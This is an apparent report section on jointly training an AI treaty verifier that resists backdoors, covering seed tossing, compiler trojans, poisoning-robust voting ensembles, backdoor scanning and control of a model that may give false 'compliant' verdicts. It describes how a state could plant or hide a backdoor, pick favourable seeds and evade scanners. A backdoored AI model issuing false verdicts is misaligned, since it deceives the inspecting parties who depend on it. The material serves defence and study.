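A real seed would be much longer, perhaps 256 bits. The states could combine two such numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. Including the state's name in each commitment matters even more with this method, because if B could copy A's commitment, B could make the combined seed all zeros without learning A's number in advance.

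### If one state refuses to reveal

One state has to reveal its number first. If A does, B can work out the seed before A can, and if B dislikes the result, it can claim to have lost its number. If the states then start again, B gets another chance. If 1% of seeds would suit B, one refusal roughly doubles its chance of getting one, to 2%, and ten refusals would raise it to about 10%.

The states can limit this in three ways.

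- **A short deadline.** B can exploit a refusal only if it can tell quickly whether a seed suits it. Training the seven-billion-weight verifier takes about 58,000 GPU-hours, so B could not test a seed within an hour without at least 58,000 GPUs. The small classifier priced earlier takes only four GPU-hours, and a deadline would be less effective there.
- **A long seed.** With a 16-bit seed there are only 65,536 possibilities. B could train the $8 classifier on all of them beforehand, for about $524,000, and look up the answer as soon as A revealed its number. Nobody could do this for a 256-bit seed.
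- **A neutral holder.** After exchanging commitments, each state could give its number to a third party, which checks it against the commitment. If B then refused to reveal its number, the third party would do so. Even if the third party leaked A's number to B, B could no longer change its own.

The states should also agree that a refusal counts against whoever refuses. The other state might accept a government's claim that it lost one number, but would be unlikely to accept that it lost ten.

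### Why the recipe comes first

The toss protects the states only if everything else is already fixed. A state that can choose among seeds can cheat without using cryptography. Suppose State B plans a particular violation, and an honestly trained verifier would miss it with 2% of seeds because of ordinary variation between training runs. If B could try 100 seeds, it would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that produces such a verifier. For the fine-tuned verifier, which costs $58 to train, the search would cost $5,800.

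Changing the recipe after the toss would work just as well. If B knows the seed and can still adjust the step size slightly or swap two files in the data, it can make many versions of the recipe, each producing different weights. Ten harmless-looking yes-or-no choices give 1,024 versions to try. If the recipe is fixed before the toss, B has only the 2% chance that a random seed will work.

After training, a state might try to get another run by complaining that the verifier is not accurate enough. The states should therefore decide beforehand which test results would justify a new run. They should toss again for any new run and after any change to the recipe, however small.

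The two states also have to agree on the pseudo-random generator beforehand, and both need to understand it. A fair seed doesn't protect them if the generator turns every seed into numbers with a hidden pattern. In 2007 cryptographers pointed out that whoever had chosen the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator in an American government standard, could have kept a secret way to predict its output. The standards agency withdrew its recommendation of the generator in 2014. The two states could avoid unexplained constants by using an ordinary hash function to produce each random number from the seed and a counter.

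### A compiler that hides its own changes

Even if both states have read every line of the training program and found nothing wrong, a backdoor is still possible. The chips run machine code that a compiler produces from those lines, and a compromised compiler can add something that is not in the source.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, why reading the compiler's source might not help either. He imagined a compiler changed to recognise the program that checks passwords and secretly make it accept a second password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would find this change, so Thompson added a second one, which recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both changes into the new copy. After compiling this version once, the attacker can delete both changes from the source. The compiler in use still contains them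 and inserts them into every later version it compiles.

The same trick could work on a training program. A dishonest compiler could make the program replace a few batches with poisoned ones in the computer's memory while leaving the files on disk clean. In the largest poisoning tests, 250 documents were enough to create a simple backdoor. Clifford and colleagues showed in 2024 that compilers for machine learning can insert backdoors that are almost impossible to detect, according to Langford and colleagues, who also cite a 2023 attack by Warnecke and colleagues that works through the hardware.

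Software developers have two defences that would be useful here. The first is the reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as a date that the compiler writes into the file. Once these differences are removed, several people can compile the program separately and compare hashes, which exposes anyone who has tampered with their own build. But if they all use a compiler that inserts a backdoor, every copy will contain the backdoor and the hashes will still match.

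The second defence, diverse double-compiling, deals with that case. David A. Wheeler published it in 2005. It requires a second, unrelated compiler and the source code of the suspect compiler.

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the unrelated compiler. The result will differ from the suspect compiler in its bits, because the two compilers write machine code differently. If both are honest, however, it will translate programs in exactly the same way.
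2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the second result with the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler is an honest product of its own source, the two files are identical.

If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's tricks, the files will differ, because the tricks are not in the source and the unrelated compiler would not add them. The unrelated compiler can have other flaws, as long as it is free of the same tricks.

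The two states can apply the same principle to joint training. If they compile the training program with different compilers, the compiled programs will differ, but both should do the same arithmetic and produce the same weights. A backdoor in one compiler would make the weights differ, so the states can check their compilers by comparing weights, as long as the arithmetic is exact.

### The same tools or different ones

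The easiest way to get identical weights is for both states to use the same chips and software, but a match is then the weakest evidence that nobody tampered with the training. If an attacker compromised a library that both states use, both runs would go wrong in the same way and the hashes would still agree. Nobody would call for a replay, and a replay on the same machines would produce the same weights.

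Much of the fastest software is closed. Arun and colleagues say they could not see or change the code of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural networks. They also warn that their system for settling disputes depends on the trainers being unlikely to collude or suffer related faults, which might happen if the trainers rented machines in the same data centre.

An accidental fault would escape notice in the same way. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give wrong answers to certain divisions, and two Pentiums would have made the same errors.

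The two states are less likely to share a fault if they use different tools. As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody has tampered with a given set of tools in a particular way. If both states use that set, there is a 1% chance that both get the same bad weights. If they use two unrelated sets, each with the same risk, the chance falls to 0.01%. But honest runs are then much less likely to produce matching weights.

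| What the states share | Difficulty of getting identical bits | What could still give both the same bad weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, closed libraries and compiler | Lowest | A fault in any of them |
| Chips and open training code, with separate compilers | Moderate | A fault in the chips or the training code |
| Open training code only | High | A fault in the training code |
| Only a mathematical description of the training | Highest | A fault in the description or the data |

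RepOps-style code, which fixes the order of every addition, would let the states move down this table. They could read the source of every operation, if its owner disclosed it, and compile it separately instead of relying on a closed library. If the code also produced identical weights on chips from two makers, an attacker would have to compromise both makers' chips and tools in ways that had the same effect. The 200-step match between AMD and NVIDIA chips shows that identical weights are achievable for short runs, though that match used exact sums instead of a fixed order.

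Chips from two different makers may still share a manufacturer and compiler code. TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced GPUs for both AMD and NVIDIA, and both companies base their GPU compilers on LLVM, an open-source project. An attack on TSMC or LLVM could therefore affect both states. The states would have to trace where each tool came from before counting two sets of tools as independent.

The states could also use fast, identical GPUs for the main run and repeat it on very different hardware. Suppose a server with ordinary processors can do 2×10¹² operations a second with the agreed arithmetic. It would take about 35 days to retrain the small classifier, so 35 such servers could finish in roughly a day. Repeating the fine-tuned model's run would take one server about eight months. The seven-billion-weight model would take it more than 1,300 years, so the states could replay only samples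 of that run.

Old machines would be especially useful for this. Someone who sabotages a chip or compiler has to make it detect the program it is meant to attack. A processor made years before the states wrote their recipe is unlikely to contain sabotage aimed at that recipe, provided nobody has updated its internal software since. Each state could also rewrite its training program without changing the arithmetic, so that sabotage designed for the published version would no longer detect it.

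If two sets of tools produce different weights, the states can trace the difference to a single operation, as in any other dispute, and compute the correct result on a third kind of machine. That would show which tools were wrong, though not necessarily whether someone had sabotaged them.

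## Whether a backdoor nobody can find can still be contained

Two states that cannot rule out a backdoor in a shared verifier can still limit the harm it could do, but no single measure protects both states. If many models trained on separate data vote on each log, a few poisoned examples cannot change a result with a large majority, though accuracy falls. If each state trains its own verifier, a backdoor in one does not reach the other, but the states then need a rule for when the verifiers disagree, and any rule that always gives a verdict favours one state. A verifier small enough to read in full avoids much of the problem if the treaty sets limits simple enough for it to check.

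Banerjee and Aarne use the term AI control for measures that try to block a model's harmful behaviour while it runs, given that doubts about the model will remain. The host state already has one such measure, because the verifier can release only a verdict. The host can tighten this limit by allowing fewer verdicts. If thirty data centres each receive a verdict, the inspecting state gets 30 bits of information, enough to show which of them work on a secret project. A single verdict for all thirty gives it one bit, but would make a violation harder to locate.

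The inspecting state gets no such protection. A false "compliant" looks the same as a true one, however narrow the channel.

### Voting among models trained on separate data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a classifier that can tolerate a known amount of poison.

1. Split the training data into *k* parts. A hash of each example's own content decides where it goes, so adding one example cannot move the others.
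2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all *k* models and take the answer with the most votes.

Each poisoned example goes into one part and affects one model. In the worst case it controls that model's vote, and every vote that changes sides cuts the lead by two. With two possible verdicts and an odd number of models, the number of poisoned examples that a result can absorb is

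⌊(votes for the winning verdict − votes for the other) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 80 of 101 models vote "not compliant" on a log and 21 vote "compliant". The lead is 59, so 29 poisoned examples can't change the verdict. Even if each one flipped a different model's vote, "not compliant" would still win 51 to 50. A thirtieth could reverse the verdict. Altering an existing example counts as a removal and an addition, so with the same lead, the verdict is safe against only 14 altered examples.

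Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that the guarantee also holds if somebody poisoned the data before training. A lead of 59 votes means that removing any 29 examples would not have changed the verdict. The states could therefore have the machine output "compliant" only when the lead is large enough, and keep the votes secret because they might reveal something about the log. Training must be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the data in each part and fix its training seed, as a joint recipe would do anyway.

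However, even when all *k* models agree, they can tolerate at most *k*/2 poisoned examples. At least 501 models would be needed to withstand the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the largest poisoning tests. With 10,000 training cases, each model would learn from about 20.

A worse problem between rivals is that the guarantee assumes a limit on the number of poisoned examples. An outsider who plants text on public websites may poison a few hundred, but a state that supplies half the training set can poison as many of its 5,000 cases as it likes. The guarantee also fails if the models share a compromised part. If all 101 start from the same base model, a backdoor in that model could control every vote.

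### What voting costs in accuracy

Each model learns from only part of the data, so accuracy falls as the number of models rises. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, German traffic signs and small photographs in ten classes. The last column below shows how many training examples could be added or removed with the method still guaranteeing the right answer for half of the test images.

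| Task | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Examples absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |

On the two harder tasks, adding models weakened the protection because the individual models became so inaccurate that their votes split and the leads shrank.

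*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested the method on about 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. A single model chose the right class 52.53% of the time, compared with 35.92% for three models and 18.29% for sixteen. Accuracy fell much less, from 97.03% for one model to 83.17% for sixteen, when the right class only had to be among the top 100 guesses. A treaty verdict has only two values, but it may depend on fine details of a log, so it could resemble either task.

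Wang and Feizi estimate how many models a training set can support by dividing its size by the number of examples that one accurate model needs. If a verifier needs 500 cases to learn its task, 10,000 cases would support about 20 models, which together could tolerate at most ten poisoned examples. Computing time is less of an obstacle. Wang and Feizi reduced training time by making each model narrower. All sixteen took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for the single large model, but they took up to eight times as long to classify the test images.

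Levine and Feizi's formula assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example always changes a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. On the ten-class photographs, ten models assessed this way could withstand up to 26.5% more changed labels, in the median case, than 1,000 models assessed with the older formula. The result covers only changed labels, and the exact calculation applies to idealised networks of infinite width. The method would be most useful if the states generated their training logs with an agreed program and doubted only the labels.

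Ghitu and Wicker extend voting to fine-tuned language models. They could certify an AI agent's use of software tools against targeted attacks that changed up to 0.5% of the training data, or 50 cases in 10,000. In practical backdoor attacks, voting reduced the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Running many language models for each answer is slow, a problem they leave open. The delay would probably be acceptable for a treaty verifier that gives one short verdict per log.

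### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Two of the cryptographers who worked on it had earlier helped prove that some backdoors are undetectable. The paper compares the defense to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

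The defender calculates the score for an input from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen inputs. Suppose the correct score follows the line 2*x* + 1, but an attacker has made the model return −10 at *x* = 3, where the right score is 7. The defender picks two random points, say 5 and 8, and gets 11 and 17 from the model. The line through those results gives 7 at *x* = 3. The attacker cannot stop this by corrupting most of the other points, because the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test. In case one of the chosen points is corrupted, the defender repeats the procedure with other random pairs and takes the median result.

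Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works when the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input, and they have a similar result for polynomials. For a linear function, the number of queries does not grow with the number of input features, *n*, but small errors in the model's answers can grow roughly in proportion to *n*.

In another class of problems, the correct answer depends mainly on a few strong patterns among yes-or-no features, as in a shallow decision tree. Here the defender can rebuild the whole model by querying the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then measuring the strength of each on fresh labelled data. The rebuilt model does not depend on anything the attacker chose.

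The proofs need no access to the weights and assume nothing about the attacker's model except good average accuracy, which the defender can check. But they assume that the correct answers have one of these simple forms, that inputs follow a known distribution, and that the attacker controls neither the distribution nor the correct labels. Real logs are unlikely to meet these conditions if the verifier has to interpret unfamiliar code. A host state also writes its own logs and may have supplied many of the labelled cases. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

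A simpler precaution would be to make several copies of a log with small random changes, run the verifier on each and take the most common verdict. This protects against some other attacks, but Goldwasser and colleagues explain that it fails against a deliberate backdoor, because the attacker can corrupt the model's answers for every input close to the one they chose.

### Searching for the backdoor anyway

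Scanning tools examine the finished model. Some, called trigger-inversion tools, search for an input pattern that reliably produces suspicious behaviour. Others look for unusual patterns in the model's internal values. Banerjee and Aarne consider this kind of model auditing significantly underdeveloped.

A scanner's success depends heavily on what its users already know about the trigger. Someone who knows the trigger is a short string can search for strings, but a real inspector may not know whether it is a string, a file path or a combination of dates. Banerjee and Aarne describe triggers with two parts, such as signs of American code together with a particular company's name, where the backdoor stays dormant in any test that includes only one of them.

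Kaneko showed that a defender can recover a learnable trigger rule from correctly labelled examples, and also tested less reliable labels from an existing trigger-inversion tool. With the tool's labels, the defender needed more examples, and the number of extra examples grew with the complexity of the rule. Kaneko tested this on only one family of rules.

Kaneko notes that defenders usually get examples of the trigger by attacking the model or investigating an incident. Under a treaty, an incident could mean that the verifier had already approved a violation. Reconstructing the rule would still be worthwhile, because blocking only the known trigger would not stop a host that could produce new ones.

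A scanner's success on planted test backdoors may also be a poor guide to whether it would catch a rival's. Suppose a scanner finds 90% of test backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, and a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has planted a backdoor. If the scanner caught the rival's backdoors at the same rate, a clean scan would reduce that chance to about 1.2%. But the rival can run any published scanner on its own trial models and propose only poison that the scanner misses. A clean scan would then leave the chance at about 10%.

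Each state could keep some of its scanning tools secret, which would make it harder for the other to prepare a backdoor that evades them. Joint training helps because both states have the complete data and weights, so each can keep searching without permission.

### A verifier for each state

If the states still do not trust a shared model, they can instead use an arrangement that Scher and Thiergart describe, in which one country builds a classifier and the other must run it on the inputs and outputs of its AI systems. The classifier can send back only a small amount of information, such as "permitted" or "not permitted", and the country running it can hide everything else. Scher and Thiergart would also conceal the classifier's workings and judgements from that country, to make evasion harder. In 2024, they estimated that the method would take one to two years to develop and would probably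 cost less than 10% as much as running the AI systems themselves.

Using a classifier the host has never seen suits the inspecting state, because the host can't search privately for logs that will pass, as it could with the weights of a shared verifier. But the host would have to let a rival's black box process its secrets, which joint training was meant to avoid. The narrow channel limits how much leaks, but the host still doesn't know what the state that built the classifier learns from each verdict.

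The host could also train its own verifier, and both verifiers could read the same logs. The table compares two rules for combining their outputs, assuming each verifier flags 2% of honest logs and misses 10% of violations.

| | Accept only if both output "compliant" | Flag only if both output "not compliant" |
|---|---|---|
| Result when they disagree | "Not compliant" | "Compliant" |
| State protected | The inspecting state, because the host's verifier cannot hide a violation | The host, because the inspecting state's verifier cannot raise an alarm alone |
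| How the protected state could cheat | The inspecting state trains its verifier to flag whatever it likes | The host trains its verifier to pass its own violations |
| False alarms | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| Missed violations | 1% | 19% |

Under the first rule, one mistaken flag is enough for a false alarm, so the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. A violation passes only if both verifiers miss it, so the miss rate is 0.1² = 1%. Under the second rule, a false alarm requires mistaken flags from both verifiers, and a violation passes if either one misses it. These figures also assume that the verifiers make mistakes independently. In practice, they would probably make mistakes on some of the same logs, so the results would be closer to those of a single verifier.

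For rivals, the error rates matter less than which state's verifier decides the verdict. The first rule lets the inspecting state's verifier produce a false finding of violation, and the second lets the host's verifier clear a real violation. Accuracy tests would not prevent either, because a backdoor can stay dormant during testing. No other rule with only two outcomes can protect both states, because when the host's verifier outputs "compliant" and the inspecting state's outputs "not compliant", the combined verdict has to match one of them.

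A third verifier could break the tie, but the jointly trained model would be a poor choice. A host that had poisoned the joint data would control two of the three votes, its own verifier's and the shared model's. A verifier from a neutral country would be safer if both states trusted that country and the host let that verifier read the logs.

Cankaya's cross-checks between each side's own clusters can detect a machine that has been tampered with but not a backdoored model, because clusters running the same backdoored model will all produce the same false verdict. The states could combine the two methods by running both verifiers on each side's cluster. If the same verifier gave different results on different clusters, something would be wrong with a machine. If each verifier gave the same result on every cluster but the two verifiers disagreed, the difference would come from the verifiers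 themselves. However, each state would have to give its verifier to its rival, which could search the weights for weaknesses.

### When the two verifiers disagree

The states could avoid choosing between the two rules by adding a third outcome, "disputed", which would lead to a closer inspection. If 30 data centres each received a weekly verdict, there would be 1,560 verdicts a year. With the same 2% false-alarm rate and entirely honest logs, the two verifiers' verdicts would differ about 61 times a year, and both would flag the same log less than once a year. A single shared verifier with that error rate would raise about 31 false alarms a year, with no second verdict to compare them against.

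For each dispute, the states could first rerun both verifiers to rule out a computer fault. If the verifiers still disagreed, a few cleared people from both countries could examine the log in a sealed room. Scher and Thiergart similarly propose that a multinational committee with no outside network connection carry out an additional inspection of material that a classifier flags. They consider some such check essential because the classifier will make mistakes, but expect it to be difficult to arrange without leaking secrets.

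Sixty-one inspections a year would expose a lot of the host's data. The states would probably limit the number of inspections per year and require a state to retrain its verifier if too many of the verifier's flags turned out to be wrong. But a host that planned to cheat might provoke harmless disputes early in the year to use up the inspections.

Disputes can also leak information, because a list of disputes would show which data centres the inspecting state's verifier had flagged, even if the host's verifier had passed them all. Cankaya faces a similar problem with deliberately triggered faults, and proposes that the two sides agree in advance how many to tolerate.

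Despite these difficulties, with separate verifiers the states would not need identical arithmetic, frozen software or an agreed training set. Each could improve its verifier whenever it liked, and would still pay for only one training run. But the states would no longer have a verdict that both had agreed in advance to accept. A state that disliked a verdict could always blame its rival's model. If both models had the same weights, it could still question the log or the recipe it signed, but it could not claim that its own model would have produced a different verdict.

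### A verifier small enough to read

Some treaty limits can be checked without a trained model. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, and a log records one program running on 25,000 chips for 30 days at 4×10¹⁴ operations a second on each chip. That comes to about 2.6×10²⁵ operations, and a few lines of ordinary code can report the violation. Both states can read that code, and there are no weights to compare.

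A trained model becomes useful when the log needs interpretation, for example to tell whether a program described as customer service is really training another model. A small decision tree might do this from about 20 measurements, such as the memory in use and the traffic between chips. A tree with four levels would contain at most 15 yes-or-no questions. If poisoned data had trained it to treat even-numbered data centres as compliant, one of those questions would be about the centre's number, and either state could object.

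Using fewer inputs also leaves less room for a secret trigger. Twenty measurements rounded to three digits can carry about 200 bits, while a common type of digital signature takes 512, so a backdoor that relied on such a signature would not work. A shorter code could still fit, so the states would also need a model that both can read.

Whether a small verifier is accurate enough depends on how the states write the treaty. For example, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a ban on all inputs and outputs about cybersecurity may be easier to enforce than a ban on only those used for offensive cyber operations. A less capable verifier can enforce a broad, simple rule, but such a rule also forbids some harmless work.

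Scher and Thiergart also argue that a classifier like theirs may still work if it misses many individual violations, because an effective breach would probably need many queries and catching even one would have serious consequences. If a verifier catches only 20% of violating logs and a breach produces 50 of them, the chance of missing them all is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. This assumes that the misses are independent, but a host that can read the whole verifier can work out which logs will pass and produce only those, perhaps by splitting a long training run into pieces that each stay under the limit.

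The inspecting state can read the verifier too, so it can look for the same loopholes and ask for another rule, such as one that adds up related runs. It would have much less chance of finding a loophole hidden in billions of weights. A readable verifier is therefore probably the better choice for limits on chip numbers, running time or total computation. It is less promising for judging the purpose of unfamiliar code, where a small model may miss too much.

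The states could also combine the two kinds of verifier. A readable program would check logs for violations of the measurable limits, and a larger model would only select other logs for closer inspection. A backdoor in the larger model could still make it skip a suspicious log or flag a harmless one, but it could not cancel a violation that the readable program had reported.
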